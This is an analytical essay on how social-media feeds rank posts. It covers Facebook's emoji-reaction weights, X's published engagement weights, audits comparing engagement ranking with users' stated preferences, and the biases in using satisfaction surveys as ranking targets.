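Facebook had added five emoji reactions ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry") to the like button before the 2018 change. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, traces the weights of these reactions through the internal documents. The company reasoned that a reaction reflected a stronger impression than a like because it took an extra step. It also tended to weight new features heavily when it wanted people to use them. Publicly, it told the news site Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes".

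| Period | Weight of "angry", in likes | Weight of "love" and "sad", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

With angry reactions weighted at 5 and likes at 1, a 6 per cent chance of an angry reaction added as much to a post's score as a 30 per cent chance of a like. One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality civic news, civic and health misinformation, toxic civic posts and anti-vaccine content. Internal research that year described political figures as "weaponizing" the angry reaction.

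Facebook responded slowly. In April 2019 it created a mechanism to demote posts that drew a disproportionate share of anger, though it is unclear from the documents where it was used or what effect it had. A proposal to reduce the weights of several reactions began to circulate in July, but managers rejected its worldwide expansion at the last minute because they did not want to treat emotions differently. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another said that posts that make people angry may be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. Further research found that users consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Facebook then cut the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020.

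Afterwards, Facebook's data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. This is the most useful result in the leaked record, because it suggests that the old weighting had exposed users to more of this content without making them more active. But Merrill and Oremus don't report effect sizes, and the cut was part of a wider adjustment. Facebook also raised the weights of "love" and "sad" and stopped counting single-character comments. Until then, a comment of just "yes" or a full stop had been worth 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. Some of the improvement may have come from these other changes. The data scientists also measured only what people saw, and seeing less graphic violence doesn't prove that anyone was better off.

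Critics of the Washington Post's story thought it overstated the role of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the headline because all five reactions had the same weight, which is a fair correction. Reason pointed out that people used "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, and quoted a writer who concluded that love was about 25 times as important to the feed. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a ranking depends on differences between posts. Anger may have added almost nothing to the average post's score and still decided which of two political posts ranked higher.

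Other weights caused similar problems. Facebook wanted people to broadcast, so it let a live video count for up to 600 times as much as other posts. According to one document, this led to the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos. The company capped the multiplier at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

Scores also had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist found posts that scored as high as a billion. Facebook usually penalized a harmful post by halving its score. This pushed an ordinary post far down the feed, but a post with a billion points still had half a billion and stayed at the top. Mathematical models with thick-tailed errors predict problems at such extreme scores, and testing the penalty on ordinary posts would not have revealed them.

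### A reaction as a count and as a label

An emoji reaction is a logged action, so it is an engagement signal. It is also the user's own label for the emotion a post evoked, given without payment and in the setting where the ranking applies. Between 2017 and 2020 Facebook collected billions of these labels a week but discarded most of their content by giving every emotion the same positive weight. An angry reaction counted more in a post's favor than a like did.

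The harm up to 2020 is therefore mainly evidence against using engagement as a target. The repair supports using emotion labels, because Facebook had to distinguish one emotion from another to make it, and could not have done so from a comment count or a total of reactions.

But the same episode shows that such labels are hard to interpret. A user who taps "angry" under a report of police brutality may be glad to have read it, or may be angry with the author. Zuckerberg once told users in a public reply that they could use the reaction to show dislike, at a time when using it on a post led the system to show them more posts like it. This problem did not arise with Mazeika and colleagues' annotators, because they had nothing to gain or lose from their answers and no post to support or oppose. A label given on a platform is also a message to the author and other readers, and people may choose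 it for its effect on them.

Facebook's data also show that pleasant reactions are not a reliable sign of quality. "Haha" and "wow", along with "angry", occurred more often on toxic content and misinformation, whereas employees considered "love" and "sad" safer. A ranking by valence would presumably reward amusement and penalise sadness, but Facebook raised the weight of "sad" to match that of "love". If people laugh at a cruel joke and feel sad about a friend's bereavement, a feed ranked by pleasantness will place the joke higher. Laughter can also be mockery, which an emoji doesn't distinguish from amusement. Amusement was the emotion that annotators reported most often in VCE, so this problem would affect a large part of any ranking built on such labels.

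### Weights in Twitter's and X's published code

Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023, under Elon Musk. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics considered the engagement weights the most important part of the release, and credited Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, with finding them in an explanatory file. A reply that the tweet's author answered counted as much as 75 retweets. The center also noted that the release lacked key parameters, the trained models and the data. Fortune (2023) reported that the code contained hints of models that detect emotions expressed in tweets, such as anger, but did not define them, so readers could not tell whether expressed emotion influenced the feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute observed that Twitter revised the file of weights soon after the release. According to Social Media Today, Twitter then did not update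 the published code for years, despite promising to maintain it.

X released a new system on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised to repeat this every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). The weights missing from that release appeared on 13 August, and Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, written for a Russian security news site. The most detailed account of the changes since then is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. It covers a release from late November or early December 2026. The table converts all the weights into likes. The 2023 figure for a report comes from the newsletter helloai.

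| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 (Antipov) | X, late 2026 (Mick) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repost | 2 | 2 | – |
| Reply | 54 | 10 | 28 (between mutual followers) |
| Reply that the author answers | 150 | – | – |
| Sharing by copied link | – | 40 | 28 |
| "Not interested" | – | −86 | −79 |
| Muting the author | – | −118 | −83 |
| Reporting the post | −738 | −468 | −331 |

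The figures are less certain than they look in a table. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*, for example, gives a predicted follow twice the weight that Antipov does. Mick stresses that "not interested" now takes more points off a post, 55.7 compared with 43.2 in August. Measured in likes, though, the penalty has become slightly smaller, because the points for a like rose faster, from 0.5 to about 0.71.

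After the August release, many people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X added a note explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, and that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Because reports are so rare, they need a large negative weight to have much effect on the score. For example, if a viewer has a 2 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.002 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.01 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts a little under 0.005.

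X says in the code's comments that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and that it counts only if the post reached the user through the home feed. If this safeguard works, the simplest form of coordinated reporting, in which a group shares a link in a chat and reports the post together, should have little effect. Members could still wait for the post to appear in their own feeds and report it then.

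When a platform publishes its weights, creators also learn which actions to ask for. A copied link counts for far more than a like, and by the end of the year the code referred to a check for "copy link bait", posts that ask people to copy the link. The same release lets X label posts that bait people into replying, sharing or clicking. According to its description, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. Mick could not confirm that X had turned this on, because the public code is missing one setting.

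Creators were soliciting engagement before they could see these weights, presumably because the money was enough incentive. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in July X was already using its AI system, Grok, to remove accounts from its creator revenue-sharing programme for soliciting engagement. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X still withholds the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, to avoid helping spammers. Outsiders can therefore see the weight given to a predicted reply, but not every decision about which posts can be ranked.

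According to Mick, another unused feature in the late-2026 code would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70 per cent if it drew over 7 reposts for every 100 likes, or an unusually large number of link clicks. X calls this "negativity". X has no angry button, so it would be inferring the audience's mood from the mix of actions people took. Many useful posts, such as flood warnings, might also draw more reposts than likes.

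In October Musk announced a model that better predicts how long a user will spend on a post, and another that identifies posts people read to the end. He also shared a chart of the seconds users spend on X each day. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* notes that X did not disclose how much influence the models have, and that an outrageous claim or a suspenseful story can hold attention just as well as a useful explanation. X has thus moved towards ranking by time spent, a measure that YouTube adopted in 2012 and that Facebook partly gave up in 2018, when it wanted less passive viewing.

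### The case for engagement

The platforms reply that people engage with what interests them. In *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system*, its public description of how it orders comments, Meta says that it wants users to see content they "enjoy and find interesting", and that its models therefore help select what they are most likely to engage with. The 11 billion weekly "love" reactions support this up to a point, as does the correlation of about 0.5 between liking a short video and finding it pleasant in the small EEG study, and people probably do enjoy most of what they click "like" on.

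Facebook has also defended its handling of the 2018 change. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that the company employs a team to track down such cases. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said in a report carried by Canal Meio that Facebook tested several versions of MSI before launch and keeps revising the formula in response to research and user feedback. Facebook did revise the formula, but it kept a positive weight on the angry reaction for more than a year after its own data scientists had linked the reaction with misinformation.

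The Integrity Institute, an organisation of current and former platform staff, reviewed the literature on engagement ranking. According to the Shorenstein Center's *Social media is designed to create strong emotions*, the institute found that platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement and that this makes users more likely to return. But it also found that engagement is negatively related to quality, with clickbait, spam and misleading headlines among the posts that draw the most engagement.

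These findings are compatible. Without information about a user's interests, a ranker will fill the feed with posts the user doesn't care about, and engagement is an easy way to get that information. The problems are concentrated among the posts with the highest predicted engagement, which are the ones a ranker mostly selects from. When Facebook tested ranking with fewer quality terms, an early gain in activity turned into a loss, according to Cunningham and colleagues. So even a company that cares only about retention has a reason not to rank by engagement alone, if it waits long enough to see the result.

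## Audits comparing engagement ranking with what users say they want

Twitter's published weights show which actions the company rewarded, but not whether users wanted to see the posts that ranked highest. Outside researchers have studied this through audits, in which they collect a platform's output and compare it with a baseline. These audits don't need the company's cooperation, and some also ask users about the posts.

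### Automated accounts and browser extensions

An auditor needs an account to see a personalised feed, and one option is to create accounts run by software. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's r/popular feed, describes these "sock-puppet" accounts as a common tool, and researchers have used them on Twitter and TikTok. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) used automated Twitter accounts, some of which followed everyone Twitter suggested. Others ignored the suggestions and followed people whom their existing connections had retweeted. Human taste could not explain the difference between the resulting networks because a script made every choice.

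Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, point out that researchers can create only a few scripted accounts (two earlier Twitter audits used eight) and that the improvised rules controlling them imitate people poorly. More importantly for this comparison, a scripted account has no preferences or feelings to report, so it can show what a platform recommends but not whether anybody wanted it.

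The alternative is to have real users install a browser extension that copies the posts a platform sends them. These users follow accounts they chose and can answer questions about what they see. But the method usually misses posts seen in the phone app, and people who are willing to install research software may differ from those who aren't.

### Twitter's ranking against the newest tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to compare Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, 806 American users took part, some up to four times, producing 1,730 pairs of feeds.

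The extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, while an overlay hid them from the user. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. They then showed the user both sets in random order. For each tweet, the user rated from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely") how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how strongly the tweet made the user feel each emotion. Users also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, the researchers also asked about hostility towards the author's opponents, which they call out-group animosity, and whether the tweet had changed the user's feelings about people on the left and right.

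Compared with the chronological feed, Twitter's ranking showed tweets with more expressed anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more out-group animosity (0.24). The tweets it selected also made users feel worse about their political out-group (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08).

The changes are smaller than they may sound because these standard deviations measure variation in users' *average* ratings, which differ less than ratings of individual tweets. Average expressed anger rose by 0.19 points on the five-step scale. Users saw at least slight anger in 26 per cent of tweets in the ranked feed and 18 per cent in the chronological feed. Among political tweets, the figures were 62 and 52 per cent for anger, and 44 and 37 per cent for out-group animosity.

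Users hardly preferred the ranked feed. They said they wanted more tweets like the one shown for 65 per cent of the ranked tweets and 63 per cent of the tweets in the chronological feed, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, the ranked feed did worse than the chronological one by 0.18 standard deviations. Users wanted more like 56 per cent of the ranked political tweets, compared with 60 per cent of the chronological ones, and the share they did not want was 22 per cent in the ranked feed and 16 per cent in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the ranking raised engagement but did little to show users more of what they said they wanted.

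The chronological feed is itself a biased baseline, because it favours accounts that post constantly, and a publisher can game it by posting more often. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological feeds and 14 times in the ranked ones. The ranked feed may also have reflected more than engagement. Tweets by Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, filled 1,387 of its roughly 17,300 places, compared with 151 in the chronological feeds. The news site Platformer had alleged that month that Twitter was artificially boosting his tweets, which he denied.

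Milli and colleagues found no significant differences between higher and lower places within the first ten, and if anything the higher-ranked tweets tended to express less negative emotion. If engagement ranking selects for anger, the angriest tweets might be expected at the very top, but ten places out of hundreds of candidates are a narrow range, so this is weak evidence against the idea. The audit shows only that the selected tweets were angrier than the newest ones, not that anger keeps rising with the engagement score.

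### Readers were angrier and also happier

Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking made readers report more happiness, but also more anger, anxiety and sadness. They had expected it to reduce those three emotions, because they assumed that pleasant feelings would bring users back and that the company would have tuned its ranking accordingly.

The table gives the changes from the chronological feed to Twitter's ranking, in standard deviations. The middle column uses labels from the language model GPT-4, which the researchers gave the same questions about the authors' emotions.

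| Emotion | Expressed, according to readers | Expressed, according to GPT-4 | Evoked in readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | +0.47 | +0.55 | +0.27 |
| Sadness | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.09 |
| Anxiety | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Happiness | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.12 | +0.12 |

A platform that compared the engagement and chronological feeds by evoked happiness alone would have chosen the engagement ranking. If it also counted unpleasant emotions, the result would depend on their weights. Under engagement ranking, evoked happiness rose by 0.085 points on the rating scale, anger by 0.107, anxiety by 0.051 and sadness by 0.032. If the platform subtracts the sum of the three unpleasant emotions from happiness, the chronological feed scores 0.105 higher. If it subtracts their average, the engagement ranking scores about 0.02 higher. Both formulas sound like reasonable measures of valence, so an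 engineer would have to decide how much happiness makes up for a given amount of anger.

It also matters whether a platform measures the emotion a post expresses or the emotion it evokes in readers. GPT-4 labeled posts in the ranked feed as expressing slightly less happiness than those in the chronological feed, although readers of the ranked feed were happier. A platform could therefore have chosen a different feed depending on which emotion it measured.

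Readers' labels and GPT-4's agree fairly well, which is reassuring because the two are likely to make different mistakes. Readers' own politics can affect how they label a tweet, while GPT-4 saw only the text, without pictures or linked pages. It returned usable answers for 24,998 of the 28,301 tweets. The largest disagreement concerns expressed anger in political tweets, where the ranking's effect was 1.47 standard deviations by GPT-4's labels and 0.75 by readers'. This is partly because GPT-4's anger ratings varied less between users' feeds, which makes the same change look larger in standard deviations. In scale points, the effects were 0.46 by GPT-4's labels and 0.30 by readers'. The researchers did not ask GPT-4 how readers would feel, so the agreement supports automated labels only for the emotion a tweet expresses.

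Ranking by enjoyment can also favour content that people later regret. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommending what people actually want with recommending what they would ideally want. The results suggest that someone tempted by a sensationalised opinion piece would enjoy it more than even-handed reporting, but would feel that the time was less well spent and be less inclined to use the service again. Neither clicks nor annotations of enjoyment during reading would capture this later judgment.

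### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to simulate a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. A second version took half a point off any tweet with out-group animosity. That deduction only breaks ties, because it is too small to drop a tweet below one the user rated lower.

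All the figures below are differences from the chronological feed in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed anger | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Feeling towards own out-group | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
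| Wanting more such tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the additional anger and hostility and made readers much happier. A platform that judged these feeds by how happy they made readers would therefore not have chosen Twitter's ranking.

The result in the last row is unsurprising, since the researchers selected the tweets using the same answers that the row reports. The rise in happiness is probably inflated because each user rated a tweet's emotional effect and its desirability within a minute or two of each other, and a good impression of the tweet would raise both ratings. A real platform would also have to predict the answers for tweets the user hasn't seen.

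The reduction in hostility came almost entirely from fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and less abuse of the reader's own side. Animosity towards the reader's opponents appeared in 34 per cent of the political tweets in Twitter's ranking and 33 per cent of those in the stated-preference feed. Users evidently disliked insults mainly when their own side was the target. The two feeds did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about their opponents.

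Milli and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of Facebook, in which ranking by engagement increased users' exposure to people of their own race or religion, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. They suggest that favouring one's political side may be a more deliberate preference than favouring one's race or religion, in which case asking people to reflect will not remove the political preference.

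The tie-breaking version halved the share of political tweets that expressed animosity towards readers' opponents, to 17 per cent, without reducing user satisfaction. This was possible partly because the question allowed only three answers, so many tweets tied. If users rated tweets from 0 to 100, there would be few ties, and a platform would have to show some tweets that users liked less to get the same reduction.

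Each user's pool contained about 20 tweets, or about 18 without duplicates, and users wanted roughly 11 of those 18. The simulated feed kept ten, so it mostly discarded tweets that users didn't want and exerted very little optimisation pressure. A platform choosing from hundreds of candidates might find civil tweets from the other side that users would welcome, as Milli and colleagues suggest. It might equally find ten tweets that all flatter the user's opinions. The simulation can't show which would happen, and about half of its pool came from the engagement ranking.

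### Toxic tweets and familiar voices

Bouchaud and colleagues also used a browser extension, but they measured what Twitter displayed without asking users whether they wanted it. They recruited 463 volunteers through newspapers, radio and advertisements on Twitter, and classified the accounts those people followed by their place in French politics. Their measure of amplification compares a type of tweet's share of the feed with its share of everything that followed accounts published:

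Amplification = (share of displayed tweets ÷ share of published tweets − 1) × 100%

In early 2023, about 2.2 per cent of tweets from followed accounts were toxic, meaning insults, threats or obscenities. Twitter amplified these tweets by 48.7 per cent, so about 33 of every 1,000 displayed tweets would be toxic instead of 22. It also amplified negative tweets by 5.8 per cent and reduced neutral ones by 8.7 per cent. Positive tweets gained 2.0 per cent, which is compatible with no change. Milli and colleagues also found that Twitter amplified negative emotion, although the people, country and labelling method were different.

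Toxic tweets received more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other tweets, which is a plausible reason for their amplification. But among tweets with any replies, Twitter displayed the one-twelfth with the highest reply rates 97 per cent less than their share. Bouchaud and colleagues suggest that this is because Twitter moves on to newer discussions. Limited display might also raise reply rates, since a tweet shown only to the author's closest followers may reach people who are unusually likely to reply.

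The two audits seem to disagree about political opponents. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking doubled the share of right-leaning tweets among the political tweets that left-leaning users saw, from 8 to 16 per cent. Bouchaud and colleagues found that it amplified ideological allies for left-wing users. But their amplification figures cover only accounts that the user follows. Among the tweets from strangers, far-right ones were about four times as common as among the tweets from accounts that left-wing users followed. A left-wing user could thus see more of their friends' agreeable tweets and more of their opponents' tweets at the same time. (For the 33 centre-right participants, Twitter reduced the visibility of allies, so the pattern isn't general.)

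### Replies and stated values on X

A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compares X's feed with users' general values instead of their opinions of individual posts. The researchers surveyed 715 American users on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and used an extension to collect their "For You" feed, which X ranks, and their "Following" feed. They then labelled the values the posts expressed.

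Posts from followed accounts reflected the users' stated values, but X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), participants mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, and the conflict appeared in their replies. By that account, the explanation in Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, is too broad. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, but Epstein told 404 Media that the algorithm seemed to learn more from them. In the weights Twitter published the year before the data collection, a predicted reply already counted far more than a predicted like.

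The mismatch was larger for Democrats. Epstein mentions that this may be because X carries more right-wing content or because Democrats reply more often to posts they disagree with. The study was observational, so it can't show which explanation is right.

A conflict of values also doesn't prove that a post was unwelcome. Someone who cares about tolerance may want to read intolerant posts and answer them. Milli and colleagues' question, whether the user wants to see tweets like this one, is a more direct measure. But people may also judge a feed by its overall mix. A user could want to see each of ten posts about an election, but not all ten in a row. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults weighed the diversity and balance of a whole feed and traded off trustworthiness against relevance.

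Users can set a ranking target by stating their values instead of rating posts one by one. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) gave people controls to weight different values, then ranked posts by how strongly they expressed those values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-based ones. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", a problem similar to the one in Milli and colleagues' simulated feed.

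Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed in August 2026 that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait". He said that X had since multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. In the post that 404 Media quotes, Bier doesn't explain how X measured ragebait, so his figure is hard to assess.

### Lasting effects

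X has since replaced the algorithm that Milli and colleagues audited in 2023. Epstein and colleagues' data, from September and October 2024, also predate the system whose code X released in January 2026. The size of the effects may therefore be quite different now, but researchers could repeat either audit on the current feed.

Even an up-to-date audit of this kind would measure only people's reactions to a few posts at one moment. A tweet that makes a user feel worse about the other party may lose its effect within hours, or small effects might build up over years of daily use. The comparison with the newest tweets could miss part of that build-up, because Twitter's ranking had already influenced which accounts users followed and what those accounts posted. If ranking had made both feeds angrier, the difference between them would understate its total effect.

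Randomised experiments that change people's feeds for weeks can measure later attitudes, but not all the effects of changing a whole platform. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. On X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks made their political opinions more conservative. Switching users the other way had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre España's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). A single-day comparison of the two feeds would not have detected this asymmetry.

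## User satisfaction surveys as ranking targets

When Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, they already had the user's answer for every tweet in the pool. A live platform has almost no such answers, since few people would keep using an app that asked them about every video. It can survey a small sample of viewers and train a model to predict the answer from a viewer's history and a video's features. It can then use the predictions to help rank every video for every viewer.

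### From a few answers to a score for every video

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model predicts ratings for everyone who didn't answer, and YouTube keeps some survey answers out of the training data to check the predictions. Search Engine Journal quotes Beaupré of YouTube describing survey answers as one signal among several, alongside likes and dislikes.

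Suppose 100 people watch a rambling ten-minute video that 40 of them would rate highly, and 100 people watch a concise six-minute video that 80 would rate highly. The first video has more total watch time, at 1,000 minutes to 600. The second has more valued watch time, which counts only the viewers who would rate the video highly, at 480 minutes to 400. Padding can still increase valued watch time. If the second creator stretches the video to nine minutes and loses a quarter of the high ratings, its valued watch time rises to 540 minutes.

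TikTok's approach is closer to the weighted sum that most feeds use. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe two surveys that appear between videos. One asks whether users liked what they recently watched, and the other asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok and, if not, why. A model predicts the probability of each answer, and the ranker adds these predictions, each with its own weight, to the scores for actions such as likes and follows. The weights are presumably negative for "I don't like it" and for specific complaints. After the launch, reports fell by 1.75 per cent, dislikes by 2.57 per cent and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06 per cent.

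### Kuaishou's one-question survey

The Chinese video company Kuaishou uses survey answers to correct a ranking model that learns mainly from behaviour. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small box at the bottom of the screen that asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The viewer can tap "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" without leaving the video. The question appears in about 0.5 per cent of views, and viewers answer it fewer than 2 per cent of the times it appears, so the company gets less than one answer per 10,000 views.

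The survey box appears only after a viewer has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. The team wanted answers from people who had seen enough to judge, but the rule excludes viewers who swiped away immediately, and they are probably the least satisfied.

To check that the survey answers were meaningful, the researchers compared them with behaviour. Users engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying and less than usual with those they called dissatisfying. This correlation suggests that the answers aren't just noise, but it doesn't show that the survey is a better measure than behaviour. The survey is most useful where the two disagree, and the correlation can't show which is right in those cases.

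With so few answers, ordinary training would drown them out. Li and colleagues therefore give the survey its own branch of the model and a small set of adjustable numbers that the behavioural data cannot change. Training compares videos in pairs and minimises

Total loss = L_main + λ₁ L_satis + λ₂ L_DPO

L_main penalises the main model for ranking two videos in the opposite order to the user's behaviour. L_satis penalises the survey branch for contradicting the user's answers. L_DPO, adapted from direct preference optimisation, a method for training chatbots, pushes the main model towards the order in the answers. It pushes harder when the survey branch separates the two videos more clearly than the main model does. The λ terms set the strength of the two survey penalties.

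The live feed uses only the main model's score. When the team raised λ₂ beyond a certain point, ranking quality fell, even though the offline test measured quality by survey answers. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to a weaker contribution from behaviour. If so, behaviour contains information about satisfaction that a small number of survey answers can't replace.

In the offline test, the new model put a satisfying video first 47.7 per cent of the time in one part of the app and 51.1 per cent in another, compared with 46.9 and 48.1 per cent for the best rival systems. Every system was trained on the survey, so the comparison doesn't show how much the survey adds to behavioural data alone. For two of the rivals, every hit rate in the first part of the app is an exact multiple of 1/32, so the test may also have been small.

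The live test ran for seven days on 5.1 per cent of the main traffic.

| Change from the existing ranking | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Likes | +0.50% | +0.24% |
| Forwarded videos | +2.18% | +2.05% |

Satisfaction and engagement both rose, so the company did not have to choose between them. Li and colleagues interpret the longer watch time as a sign of sustained value to users, but a week is too short to establish that. Facebook's feed with fewer quality terms, for example, still looked like a success after a month.

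The test also measures satisfaction using the same survey question whose answers trained the model. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) treats Kuaishou's survey answers as an approximate ground truth for measuring bias in behavioural signals. The answers can serve that purpose for a ranker that has not learned from them, but once they are part of the target, a rise in "satisfied" answers mainly shows that training worked.

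### Facebook's "bad for the world" model

Around the 2020 US election, a Facebook team trained a survey-based model to predict which posts users would consider "bad for the world" and moved those posts down the feed. According to The New York Times' *Roiled by Election, Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, early tests reduced the visibility of objectionable content but also the number of times people opened Facebook, a measure executives watched closely. An internal summary called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

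The team then demoted more posts, but less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in the feed than the first version, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved the change. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told The New York Times that virtually every product decision involves tensions and that the company has a framework for making them accurately. In this case, engagement effectively limited how much weight the survey prediction could have.

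It is hard to say whether users lost anything from the stronger version. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people control whether they open an app but not when they close it, so fewer sessions would suggest the feed had become less valuable to them. But if people opened Facebook out of habit, or to see how a quarrel was going, they may have been no worse off for opening it less.

The survey questions may partly explain why Facebook's result differed from Kuaishou's. A user can be satisfied with a post and still think it bad for the world, so demoting such posts can remove what people came to see. Selective publication may also explain some of the difference. TikTok and Kuaishou chose to publish papers about systems they had launched, while Facebook's first test became public through an internal document. Other survey targets could have lowered usage without anyone outside the companies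 hearing about them.

### If satisfied users answer twice as often

Suppose satisfied viewers answer 2 per cent of surveys and dissatisfied viewers answer 1 per cent. If a platform surveys 10,000 viewers, half of them satisfied, it gets 100 answers from satisfied viewers and 50 from dissatisfied ones. Measured satisfaction is then 67 per cent, although only 50 per cent of the viewers are satisfied. If satisfied viewers give five stars and dissatisfied viewers give two, the measured average is 4.0 instead of the 3.5 it would be if everyone answered.

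| Truly satisfied | Satisfied among those who answer | True average rating | Measured average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 67% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 89% | 4.4 | 4.7 |

If the same two-to-one ratio held for every video, the bias would not change the order of a feed ranked by this measure alone. The order can be wrong when the ratio varies. For example, suppose a lecture satisfies 60 per cent of its viewers, and satisfied and dissatisfied viewers are equally likely to answer. A prank satisfies only 50 per cent, but its satisfied viewers are twice as likely to answer as the others. The lecture scores 60 per cent and the prank 67 per cent, so the prank ranks higher.

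Real surveys do seem to overrepresent satisfied users. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) studied a large Google recommender whose users answered about 2 per cent of surveys, and found that response rates were higher where ratings were higher. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used chat logs from a customer chat service to infer that customers who gave no rating had probably had worse experiences.

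The Google team corrected for this by predicting how likely each user was to answer about each item, then dividing the weight of each answer by that probability. In the example, each satisfied answer would count 50 times and each dissatisfied one 100 times, which restores the true 50 per cent. In a live test, the correction reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. It fell more among users who rarely answered and rose slightly among those who answered most. Yu and colleagues used the same method at TikTok, where the model's AUC for satisfaction answers rose from 0.742 to 0.766.

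But the correction can use only what the platform has recorded. If the satisfied and dissatisfied viewers in the example have the same history, device and watch time, the model will give them all the same 1.5 per cent chance of answering, and measured satisfaction will stay at 67 per cent. Nobody can detect this error from the answers alone, because that would require knowing how satisfied the non-respondents were.

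*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that comparing two random groups of users doesn't remove the problem either, because the change under test can affect who answers. If a new feed annoys dissatisfied viewers so much that only 0.5 per cent of them answer, measured satisfaction in the example rises to 80 per cent even though no one is happier. In Kuaishou's live test, a measure that seems to be the share of questionnaires with a positive or negative answer rose by 1.6 to 1.7 per cent. Satisfied answers rose by less, so a change in who answered could explain some of the improvement.

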